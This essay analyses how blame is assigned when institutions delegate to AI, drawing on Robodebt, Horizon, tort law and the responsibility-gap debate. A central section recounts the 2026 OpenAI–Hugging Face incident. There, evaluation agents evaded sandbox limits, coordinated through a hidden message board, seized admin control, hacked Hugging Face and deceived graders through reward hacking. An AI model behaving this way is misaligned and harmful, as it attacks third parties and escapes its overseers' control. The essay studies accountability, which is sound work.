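When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people in the die game, and only slightly more in a game about paying tax. Human agents followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024, since replaced by newer ones, followed roughly 60% to 95%. Explicitly prohibiting cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

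The result from the dial experiment is the most relevant for judging an institution. A manager who tells an agent to "cut the cost per case" may never have to say, or even think, that it should cut corners. An investigator should therefore not treat a vague instruction as a sign of innocence, and should find out whether the manager could easily have given a more exact one. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. They found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that cheating increased.

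None of this shows how people behave when a catastrophe is possible. The participants risked a few cents or francs, and the laboratory games were anonymous and usually over in an hour. Participants also knew exactly what harm each choice would do, while a board that gives an AI control of a power network is accepting a small chance of a very large loss. People might be much more careful when lives are at stake, or much less careful when the danger seems remote. The participants who punished others in Zurich also saw who had delegated to whom, which the public often learns only after years of inquiry.

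### Agency laundering and accountability sinks

In 2019 the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham named one abuse of delegation "agency laundering". By their definition, which Porter quotes, a party does this when it obscures its own moral responsibility by having a technology or process act, and lets this stop others from demanding an account. The name is an analogy to money laundering, in which someone passes money through other hands to hide where it came from.

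The writer Dan Davies calls an arrangement an "accountability sink" when a rule or system makes a decision and nobody can be made to answer for it. Complaints go to a clerk who has no power to change the result and never reach the people who do. Laundering is something a party does, but a sink can develop without anyone wanting it. For example, a company might automate refunds to save money and forget to give its call centre a way to correct mistakes.

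An opinion piece in The Contrarian applies Davies's term to AI companies. It argues that talk about what a superintelligent AI might decide distracts from what its makers are choosing now, and that OpenAI, which had deployed its own agents, benefited from this distraction after the Hugging Face break-in. But calling an agent autonomous creates a sink only if the description stops people from getting an answer out of the company.

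An investigator can tell a sink from honest delegation by following a few complaints through the institution. If a household writes to the grid company about dangerous switching, the letter should reach someone who can restrict the agent, and the file should show what that person did with it. The company has a sink if it answers every letter by saying that the system made the decision.

Showing that an institution laundered responsibility requires evidence about what people knew and said. Emails may show that managers chose the system because it would be harder to challenge than a person, or that they kept information from a regulator. An institution also invites suspicion if it credits the system's successes to good management but blames its failures on the machine acting independently. Honest delegation can go badly wrong too, but an institution that delegated honestly will say who gave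 the authority, on what evidence, and who has to answer for the result.

### Robodebt

Two official inquiries have examined automated systems with authority over large numbers of people. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched records and did simple arithmetic, and the British Post Office's Horizon was faulty accounting software. The cases show how institutions behave when they trust a machine more than the people it harms. Neither system was AI in today's sense. They did not learn from experience or choose their own methods, so the cases cannot show how to judge an institution when its AI does something nobody could have predicted.

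Robodebt was used from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It often took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned $26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while she earned nothing. Averaging made it look as if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, even while on benefits, so the system calculated a debt. She then had to prove the debt was wrong, perhaps with payslips that were several years old.

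The scheme was unlawful, and many of those it pursued owed nothing. ACOSS (2026), the national body for Australia's community services, says it harmed hundreds of thousands of people. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, the scheme was linked to suicides. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026) describes how the welfare agency took $11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, in 2017.

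A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023 and, in a sealed chapter, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC (2026) published its findings on 11 March 2026, after hearing more than 40 witnesses. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials of another department who were preparing the proposal for a committee of Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a senior official in that other department, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017.

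Both findings match failures in the table above. Cabinet gave the authority on evidence that an official had distorted, which partly excuses the ministers and counts heavily against the official. Misleading the Ombudsman interfered with an outside check when it might have stopped the scheme. It also comes close to agency laundering, because it kept the Ombudsman from getting a true account. But these two deceptions do not explain how the scheme ran for four years while people across the country told the government its sums were wrong.

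The NACC cleared the other four people of corruption, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had initiated the scheme and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that, according to the NACC, he failed to realise the advice was misleading because of shortcomings in federal departments. This resembles the cases that interest Pettit, in which the organisation fails although a particular person inside it has an excuse. The four may still have been at fault, because the NACC was looking for corrupt conduct in specific events, and a minister can be careless without being corrupt.

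The NACC's findings led to no criminal charges. The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors could not use important admissions the two had made to the NACC against them in a criminal court. Compelling people to testify can make it harder to prosecute them, so anyone setting up an inquiry should decide early whether learning what happened matters more than keeping a prosecution possible. The sealed chapter had also recommended investigations by the federal police, a legal professional body, department heads and the public service commission. Canberra Daily reports that all of these have ended.

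### Horizon

The Post Office, which the British government owns, kept its branch accounts on Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as independent business people, had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed. When faults in the software produced false shortfalls, the Post Office demanded payment and prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting.

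The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015. The BBC reports that the Post Office wrongly accused more than 900. Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal, and found that at least 59 others had contemplated suicide.

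That volume deals mainly with the harm and with compensation, but it also addresses what staff knew. According to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*, Williams was satisfied that senior staff, and some less senior staff, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. That finding is enough to fault the institution for ignoring warnings, even before anyone establishes what each person knew. An institution that uses a computer's figures to send people to prison has a particularly strong duty to find out whether the figures are right.

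The Post Office insisted that Horizon was accurate and blamed the sub-postmasters, who used the software but could not see its faults. This put them in a moral crumple zone. Their wrongful convictions also helped protect Horizon's reputation, because each one looked like further proof that dishonest people had caused the shortfalls.

The Post Office (2025) apologised in its response to the first volume. Its chair, Nigel Railton, said that many people had made choices over two decades that harmed others, and that "as an organisation, we let them down". The Post Office was right to accept blame as an organisation, but individuals also made those choices, and the apology does not identify them. Thompson's objection to blaming only the organisation applies here.

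Most of the consequences so far have been financial. By the time the Post Office formally responded to the inquiry's recommendations, compensation schemes had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*. Because the government owns the Post Office, taxpayers, who did nothing wrong, bear most of this cost. The compensation was due anyway, but it gives former managers little reason to feel they have answered for what they did.

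By July 2026 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had published only the first volume of its report, according to its website. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest would appear in September 2026 at the earliest, and probably later. It also reported that the police were waiting for the full report before recommending charges to prosecutors. More victims will probably die before then. Evidence also gets worse as people forget what they knew or leave the institution, so an inquiry that judges the institution first can make it harder for a court to judge the people who ran it.

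## Judging the developer

Horizon's false shortfalls came from coding errors, so in principle someone could trace each one to the programmer who made it. The developer of an AI agent has often written nothing comparable. In the grid case, no line of code contains the command that caused the blackout, and the developer can truthfully say that nobody programmed the agent to issue it. But people are often to blame for harms they did not plan in detail, and courts have long had to decide how much of a harm someone must have been able to foresee to be held responsible for it.

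### The kind of harm and the exact event

In 1958, workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took one of the lamps to explore, and it fell into the hole. The paraffin vapour exploded and burned him severely. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns were a kind of injury that a child could foreseeably suffer from an unguarded lamp, even though nobody could reasonably have expected the explosion.

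*Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, decided a year later, reached the opposite result. Someone knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. Everyone knew the liquid might splash, but instead the heat set off a chemical change in the cover, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, so the employer was not liable. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and much depends on how broadly a court describes the harm.

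The same difficulty arises with AI. A sensible test is whether a careful developer would have known from the description of the harm what to do. "The system might do something harmful" is too vague, because every developer would then foresee every harm and fault would no longer matter. Requiring the developer to have foreseen the exact command, line and afternoon is too strict, because no developer would ever be at fault. "The agent sometimes issues commands that overload a line" is specific enough to give the grid developer a reason to retrain the agent, put an independent check on its commands, or refuse to sell it with automatic execution. The developer had seen unsafe commands in its own tests, so it could foresee the kind of harm that followed.

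### What developers can now predict

Matthias's premise that makers cannot predict what a learning machine will do is still true of single actions. But developers now test their models extensively before release and publish the results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and known risks. Developers often know that a model has a dangerous tendency and roughly how often it appears.

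One such tendency is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward or passes a test without doing the task as its designers intended. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in calls this a long-standing problem that the company has studied extensively and that occurs in all current frontier language models. A blog post, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face ExploitGym Incident*, summarises a study in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each. All five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs. Some of the cheating involved attacks on systems unrelated to the task.

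If an agent cheats in one run out of ten, a developer that starts 10,000 runs should expect about 1,000 cases of cheating, and it chooses to start them with that expectation. Matthias would reply that such figures are only statistical. That objection has some force for a single run, but a developer decides about many runs at once.

A developer's knowledge also depends on what it chooses to measure. After the break-in, OpenAI created a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its customers. Such a test is easier to think of after an incident than before one. Still, a developer that has reason to suspect a tendency and doesn't test for it has no better excuse than John, who threw away his booklet.

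Matthias's premise remains plausible for behaviour that no reasonable test would have revealed, including behaviour that a model shows only when it is not being tested. A developer that had looked carefully and found nothing would have a good excuse for the first such harm, but a much weaker one for the second.

### The Hugging Face incident as a series of decisions

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Most of the relevant agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but they reached both and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was the developer, the deploying institution and the employer of the operators, so there was no customer to share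 the blame.

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents rogue and present the incident as 64 days of human decisions, from 26 May to 29 July. Their dates match those in OpenAI's technical report, which also describes some earlier signs and some containment steps that they leave out.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
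|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training runs try to get around limits on internet access and start leaving each other messages |
| Around 26 May | An internal team observes an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
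| 5–6 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service. They take it offline, cancel the agents' credentials and block the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | After a third alert, OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and stops the ExploitGym evaluations |
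| 23 July | Staff report that all work using this family of research models has shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version from the same family and shuts it down |

Nguyen and colleagues make the early decisions look worse than they were by citing about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages alongside the alert of 27 June. Those figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The report counts messages sent on a later message board between 8 and 13 July, so the on-call staff in June were not looking at activity on that scale. METR found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents went on to take part in the attack.

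The critics also write that OpenAI took about nine weeks to stop its experiments. On 20 July, 55 days after the internal team's observation, it stopped the evaluations that had led to the break-in. It spent the next nine days shutting down the models. Those nine days cannot have caused the break-in, which was over by 13 July, but a developer that needs several days to find and stop every copy of a dangerous model might not be able to contain a worse incident.

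Outsiders have confirmed only part of this history. METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for the signs in May and the staged shutdown. An investigator can give considerable weight to what a company admits against its own interest, such as the advice of 27 June, but should be slower to accept its explanations. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where it notes otherwise.

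The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The damage was too limited to be a catastrophe, but an inquiry into one would have to judge the same kinds of decisions.

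### Which decisions were at fault

The advice of 27 June is the easiest decision to criticise but perhaps not the most blameworthy. The staff on call knew that agents were using a message board and moving through the internal network, but they may not have known what another team had seen in May. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know how significant the messages were. As at the grid company, where different staff each knew part of the danger, this counts against the organisation more than against whoever was on call that day.

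The resumption on 7 July is harder to defend. By then, responders knew that agents in this kind of evaluation had taken administrator control of a service they were supposed only to use. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents then found a previously unknown one. OpenAI could not have foreseen that particular flaw, but it could have foreseen that agents which had broken out of their limits once would try again, and that fixing the known weaknesses would therefore not be enough.

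OpenAI's main defence is that the incident came from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. Someone knew of each of these before 7 July. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and responders saw it again in June.

It was also public knowledge that some of the tasks might be impossible. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the paper that introduced ExploitGym warned of this, and only an estimated 60% to 70% of the tasks can be solved in the standard setup. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks it used (22%), and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI may not have expected this combination of factors, but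 a developer that gives persistent agents impossible tasks after some of them have already broken the rules can see that more rule-breaking is likely without foreseeing the whole chain of events.

OpenAI's training may have been at fault too. The company reviewed its records and found that it had sometimes rewarded models for the wrong conduct. One agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed the systems around them more often as training went on, and improper data sharing rose sharply. Nobody at OpenAI wanted this, but a developer chooses what to reward, and no user or operator can undo that choice afterwards.

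It is less clear whether OpenAI should have noticed in time. The models often stated openly in their reasoning that they were trying to deceive the grader. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that being able to detect something in one record is different from having a system that flags it across millions. OpenAI's review covered millions of records and used its latest techniques, some of which may not have been available in May. An investigator would have to find out which searches were feasible then and whether anyone had proposed them.

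Outside experts disagree less than one might expect. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, published in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barry (2026) argues that expert assessments and tests had already led people to expect models with this much hacking ability, so the event did not require a sudden jump in capability. This shows that the agents were known to be *able* to do it, not that they were likely to. In follow-up notes on ExploitGym, Barry adds that the standard instructions asked only for an attack on one program through one specified weakness. Unless OpenAI had changed them a great deal, the agents exceeded their instructions when they attacked another company.

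In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who started the team at Meta that tested models for hacking ability, says of the OpenAI incident that "we could have predicted this". He names several organisations, including Anthropic and Meta, that had similar incidents within about a year. He thinks the industry failed to take basic precautions, though he has since co-founded a security company and says he cannot speak directly to what happened inside OpenAI. In Kate Conger's *Autonomous Threat*, Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, says OpenAI did not adequately isolate the test and questions whether such tests are worth the danger.

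OpenAI had a reasonable case for switching off some safeguards, since they would have hidden the model's true ability, and it needs to know what a model can do before it can design safeguards. That justifies running the test, but not behind barriers that agents had recently got through. On the public evidence, OpenAI was probably at fault for resuming on 7 July without much stronger isolation, although no one had to anticipate that Hugging Face would be a target. Before blaming an individual, an investigator would need to know who approved the resumption and whether that person had heard about the events of May.

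Nguyen and colleagues also mention that OpenAI has fired three researchers who raised alarms about its internal processes. The researchers' warnings would considerably strengthen the case against the company if they were about these evaluations and came before July. Otherwise, they would have little bearing on the break-in.

### What each legal route requires

At a panel in Washington in October 2026, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, said of AI agents that "the lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company". Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that the speakers thought existing law was a starting point but would not give a clear answer in every case. The developer can be held responsible in four ways, each with different requirements.

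| Route | What the claimant or prosecutor must show | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury the law recognises | Proving which precaution was missing; purely financial losses |
| Product liability | The system is a product, it was defective or lacked proper warnings, and the defect caused the harm | Whether software counts as a product; models never sold |
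| Computer-misuse law | Someone had the required state of mind when accessing a computer without permission | Nobody at the company intended the access |
| Developer as the customer's agent | The customer handed over one of its own functions, and a law makes its agents liable | Few laws outside employment fit |

**Negligence.** In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose an independent check on the grid agent's commands costs $2 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $4 billion blackout from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. The expected yearly loss falls from $8 million to $0.8 million. The check therefore saves $7.2 million a year for $2 million, so a careful developer would have included it or insisted that its customer do so. For rare catastrophes, these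 probabilities are guesses, and two honest experts may differ by a factor of ten. The formula is still useful because the claimant must name a precaution and the developer must explain why it was not worth taking.

A claimant who overcomes that problem may still fail because of the type of loss. Courts in the United States and England often refuse to award damages in negligence for lost income if the claimant suffered no injury or property damage. A household whose medical equipment failed in the blackout would therefore have a better claim than a shop that only had to close, even if the shop lost more money.

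American **product liability** law treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Courts applying this test ask many of the same questions they would ask in a negligence case. They have not settled whether an AI system is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed over the design of Character.AI, a chatbot app, but distinguished the design from the ideas the chatbot expressed. The grid agent is easier to treat as a product, because the complaint is about what it did to the breakers. OpenAI's research model would be hard to treat as one, because the company never sold it or offered it to anyone.

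**Computer-misuse law** would be hard to apply to the developer in the Hugging Face break-in, although prosecutors would have a strong case against a person who had done what the agents did. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that someone access a computer intentionally and without authority. Some of its offences cover reckless damage, but the access must still be intentional. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. That does not establish the developer's intent, because courts attribute the knowledge of employees to a company, and an AI agent is not an employee. The statute also lets victims sue in some circumstances, but it expressly excludes lawsuits over the negligent design of software. The case would be much more serious if an email showed that a manager expected the agents to attack outsiders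 and let them continue, but nothing public suggests that such an email exists.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs argued that Workday, the software's developer, was an agent of the employers that used it. Federal discrimination law makes an employer's agents liable as well as the employer. In July 2024, the court accepted that Workday might be such an agent because its software allegedly rejected and recommended applicants, a task traditionally done by employers. A company would not be an agent just because an employer used its spreadsheet to sort applicants. In May 2025, the court allowed the age-discrimination claims to go forward as a nationwide group action, again without deciding whether Workday had discriminated.

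The reasoning in *Mobley* appeals to people who want developers to answer for the functions their systems take over, but most disasters are not covered by a similar statute. The families in the blackout could say that the grid developer had taken over the network's switching, but they would still need a law that made it liable for that. They would probably rely on negligence, and in California the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted autonomously.

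The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving negligence toward a particular victim. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. By early November, according to Nguyen and colleagues, the FTC, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident, though these inquiries are not findings of fault.

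### The European rules and the proposals that are not yet law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, removes some of these difficulties. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the developer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older products.

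The directive also requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release, so the maker of Matthias's elevator could not escape liability merely because the elevator learned its faulty behavior after installation. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. For a neural network that nobody can interpret, this may matter more than the rule about fault.

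Developers still have one defence, which is close to Matthias's argument. They can avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer's own ignorance is not enough. Member states may restrict the defence. A developer whose own tests had shown unsafe commands, as in the grid case, could hardly use it.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, except property or data used only for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, so the shop that closed during the blackout would get nothing for its lost sales, and a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim at all. European rules also tend not to cover testing inside a company before release. Küsters notes that the EU's AI Act exempts such testing, so the break-in probably did not have to be reported under that law.

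A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose claims depend on fault by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each member state's law, and a business that loses money in a blackout may have a very different chance of winning in Paris than in Warsaw.

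The AI Agent Accountability Act is a bill announced in the United States on 1 October 2026, and Singapore's media regulator published a discussion paper in 2026. Neither is binding, so before relying on either, an investigator would have to check whether it had led to a binding rule by the time the system acted.

### Contracts that make the customer "solely responsible"

Suppose the grid developer's contract says that the grid company is "solely responsible" for everything the agent does. This may stop the grid company from suing the developer over its own losses. If the contract also contains an indemnity, the grid company may have to repay the developer for money the developer pays to others. Courts limit such terms in some situations. In Britain, for instance, a business cannot use a contract term to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

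The families in the blackout never signed the contract, so it does not take away their claims. In 1916, New York's highest court reached a similar result in *MacPherson v. Buick*. A wooden wheel on a new car collapsed and injured the driver, who had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. Another company had made the wheel. The court held Buick liable because Buick could have found the weakness with a reasonable inspection and knew that people other than the dealer would use the car. The revised European directive goes further and forbids contract terms that limit the protection it gives injured people.

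An indemnity may still determine who ends up paying. If the developer pays the families and the grid company has to reimburse it, the grid company bears the loss. If the grid company cannot afford to reimburse the developer, the developer bears the loss. A family's contract with its electricity supplier may also limit what the family can claim from the supplier, which would make the developer a more attractive defendant.

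Contract terms that make the customer responsible have little bearing on moral blame. An agreement about who will pay doesn't establish that either party was careful. Blaming the customer is most reasonable when the customer controlled the agent's powers and had the information to use them safely. It is much less reasonable if the developer hid its test results or could change the model overnight without telling anyone. A contract that describes the danger in detail may count against the developer, because it shows that someone there had thought of it. Standard wording that disclaims everything is much weaker evidence of that.

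### The developer's best defences

Three defences can move much of the blame to the customer, a user or an outsider. OpenAI could not use any of them for the break-in, because it ran its own model.

**The customer changed the system.** If the grid company retrained the agent to save money and the retraining made it ignore line limits, the developer may have had nothing to do with the fault. The European directive treats a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as its manufacturer. The hardest cases involve models that anyone can download and alter, and Keith reports that liability becomes less certain when several parties have modified one. Investigators can test whether the change mattered by giving the original version the same inputs that the altered one received before the disaster. If the original issues the same command, the change probably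 made no difference. If it doesn't, the developer has a good defence, unless it made its safeguards easy to remove and knew customers were removing them.

**Someone misused it.** A developer is less responsible if a user deliberately directs an agent to commit a crime. This defence is strong when the misuse was unusual and the developer had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A company that sells a tool for attacking networks to anyone with a credit card has a weak defence, because it could have predicted that a customer would attack a network. Using a product as its advertising encourages is not misuse. If the grid developer's salespeople had promised savings from running the agent without supervision, the developer could not claim that the grid company misused the agent by turning on automatic execution.

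A developer may say in its defence that the customer ignored a warning. Sparrow accepted this defence for the programmers of autonomous weapons. A warning shifts the blame only if it reaches someone who can act on it and is specific enough to act on. "AI can make mistakes" is too vague to be useful, and customers already know it. Suppose instead that the developer had written to the grid company's head of operations that the agent sometimes overloaded lines during storms, enclosed the test results, and advised against automatic execution until it had fixed the problem. If the head of operations turned on automatic execution anyway, most of the blame for the blackout would belong to the grid company.

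The developer might still bear some responsibility after sending a letter warning of the danger. Under American product law, makers are generally expected to remove a danger when they reasonably can, not just warn of it. If the developer could have blocked automatic execution with a small change to the software, it should explain why it sent a letter instead.

Many AI developers also keep control over their product after selling it, unlike the maker of a lathe. They run the model on their own computers, see at least some of what it does, and can restrict or withdraw it at any time. Once such a developer learns that its warning is being ignored, it is no longer just a supplier, because it is deciding each day to let the agent continue, like the manager who leaves a dangerous power in place.

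## Testing whether any blame is left with no one to bear it

In the grid case, an investigator can easily find someone to blame. The developer shipped an agent that had issued unsafe commands in its tests, and the company let such commands take effect without approval. To test whether there can be blame that no one bears, we need a version of the case in which nobody made these mistakes.

In the careful grid case, the developer tests the agent for two years and finds no unsafe command. A separate program checks each command, and the company keeps enough trained staff to run the network by hand. The agent prevents small power cuts that used to kill about three people a year who relied on medical equipment at home. Engineers estimate that it also brings a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that would kill 500 people, an average of half a death a year. The regulator sees these figures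 and approves the agent. In the fourth year, a combination of faults nobody has seen before leads the agent to issue a command that passes the check. The network collapses faster than the staff can react, and 500 people die.

### A test in three questions

After judging each party, an investigator can ask three questions about what is left:

1. Was the harm somebody's wrong, or only a misfortune?
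2. Did anyone culpably create the risk earlier?
3. If something is still missing, is it blame, an answer or compensation?

To tell a wrong from a misfortune, it helps to imagine that a person had done what the AI did, with the same information. If a competent person could have done it without fault, the harm was a misfortune and there is no blame to assign. Sparrow's aircraft bombs soldiers who want to surrender, which is a wrong, because a pilot who did that would have committed a war crime. The comparison is less reliable when no person could do the AI's job, such as adjusting thousands of switches a second.

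The search for an earlier fault should cover everyone who built, approved, supervised or could have stopped the system. The fault has to be relevant to the harm. An engineer who falsified his expenses while installing the agent did something wrong, but it didn't make a blackout more likely. If the investigator finds a relevant fault, the person who committed it bears the blame, even if the fault was small compared with the disaster. Philosophers disagree about whether bad luck can make a careless person more blameworthy. If it can, the careless person bears the extra blame too.

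The last question is needed because people who complain that "nobody is responsible" may mean that nobody deserves blame, that nobody will explain what happened, or that nobody will pay. A government could compensate every family in the careful grid case within a month and still not explain why their relatives died.

### Whether blame leads back to the decision to deploy

Some sceptics think that a proper search for earlier decisions will always find someone responsible. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a task keep all their responsibility for the result. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, illustrates this with hospital managers who have to divide money between treatments. They would be responsible if they divided it themselves, so it is hard to see why having a machine do it should relieve them of responsibility.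 Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, similarly describe clinicians who use an AI lottery to allocate scarce resources. On Di Nucci's view, the clinicians are as responsible as if they had made the allocation by throwing darts at a board.

The dartboard comparison is convincing because the clinicians know and accept the lottery's rule. But an agent that chooses its own way to reach a goal may do something its users would never have accepted. Danaher also replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the decision that follows is blameworthy. Two farmers who disagree about a field can sensibly ask an arbitrator to divide it, and they have done nothing wrong if the arbitrator divides it badly.

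In the careful grid case, the search leads back to managers and a regulator who chose the option expected to save more lives. As with Hilbert's layers, finding that people made a choice does not show that the choice was wrong.

### Whether known unpredictability is a fault

Another argument starts from what people did know when they deployed the system. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares them to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure and did not know one was coming, but she knew one might and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that someone who knowingly takes a risk is responsible for the result, meaning that they are a candidate for punishment, though punishment need not follow.

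A good reply to most claims of a responsibility gap is that people are to blame for giving power to a system they did not understand. Suppose a company gives a barely tested agent control of a region's electricity and then says that nobody could have known what the agent would do. If that is true, the company should not have given it so much power. The more damage a system can do, the more its users should know about its behaviour before they rely on it.

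But the example leaves open whether the driver's risk was reasonable. If she had gone ten years without a seizure and her doctor had declared her fit to drive, most people would pity her as well as the cyclist. The managers in the careful grid case are more like this version of the driver, because they measured the risk, limited it and had a good reason to accept it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* itself allows that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

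### Whether anything is missing, and whether it is new

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises his argument, if we can trace responsibility to people, they are responsible. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fit target for blame either, the demand for someone to blame was never legitimate. Peter Königs, another critic, has asked those who believe in responsibility gaps to say more exactly when they occur and why they would matter.

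Tigard is right about blame in the careful grid case. No one becomes culpable because the families want a culprit, however badly they may want one. His argument is weaker when applied to explanations, because people can owe an explanation without having done wrong, as the woman minding her neighbour's dog owed one to the postman.

Other sceptics say that the gap is not new. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) suggests that similar gaps arise whenever a car or a pet dog causes harm. Lang and colleagues report Alex London's observation that doctors already rely on overall impressions they cannot fully explain and on drugs whose workings are unclear. Even if the gap is old, it still exists, and AI could make it more common by taking over work from people who could have answered for it. The older cases are more useful as a source of remedies. Many countries compensate people for rare vaccine injuries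 without asking who was at fault, and air accident investigators explain crashes without assigning blame.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that a gap might do little harm. People hold one another responsible partly to prevent further wrongs and partly to affirm the victim's worth. But an engineer can often repair an AI system without anyone being punished, and a funeral can also affirm the victim's worth. After a disaster, however, families have little reason to trust a repair that the company made in private, and they do not learn from a funeral why their relatives died.

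### When everyone acted reasonably

Defenders of the gap can point to cases like Lang and colleagues' "deferential radiologist". A radiologist thinks a patient's tumour may be malignant. An AI system, which is more accurate than he is, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment starts too late. Without the AI, the radiologist would have trusted his own correct judgement.

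Meeting an accepted standard is a good defence against blame only if the standard itself is good. The maker of a diagnostic system that is right 97.5% of the time could claim a similar allowance to a factory whose customer accepts batches with 2.5% defective goods. But in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

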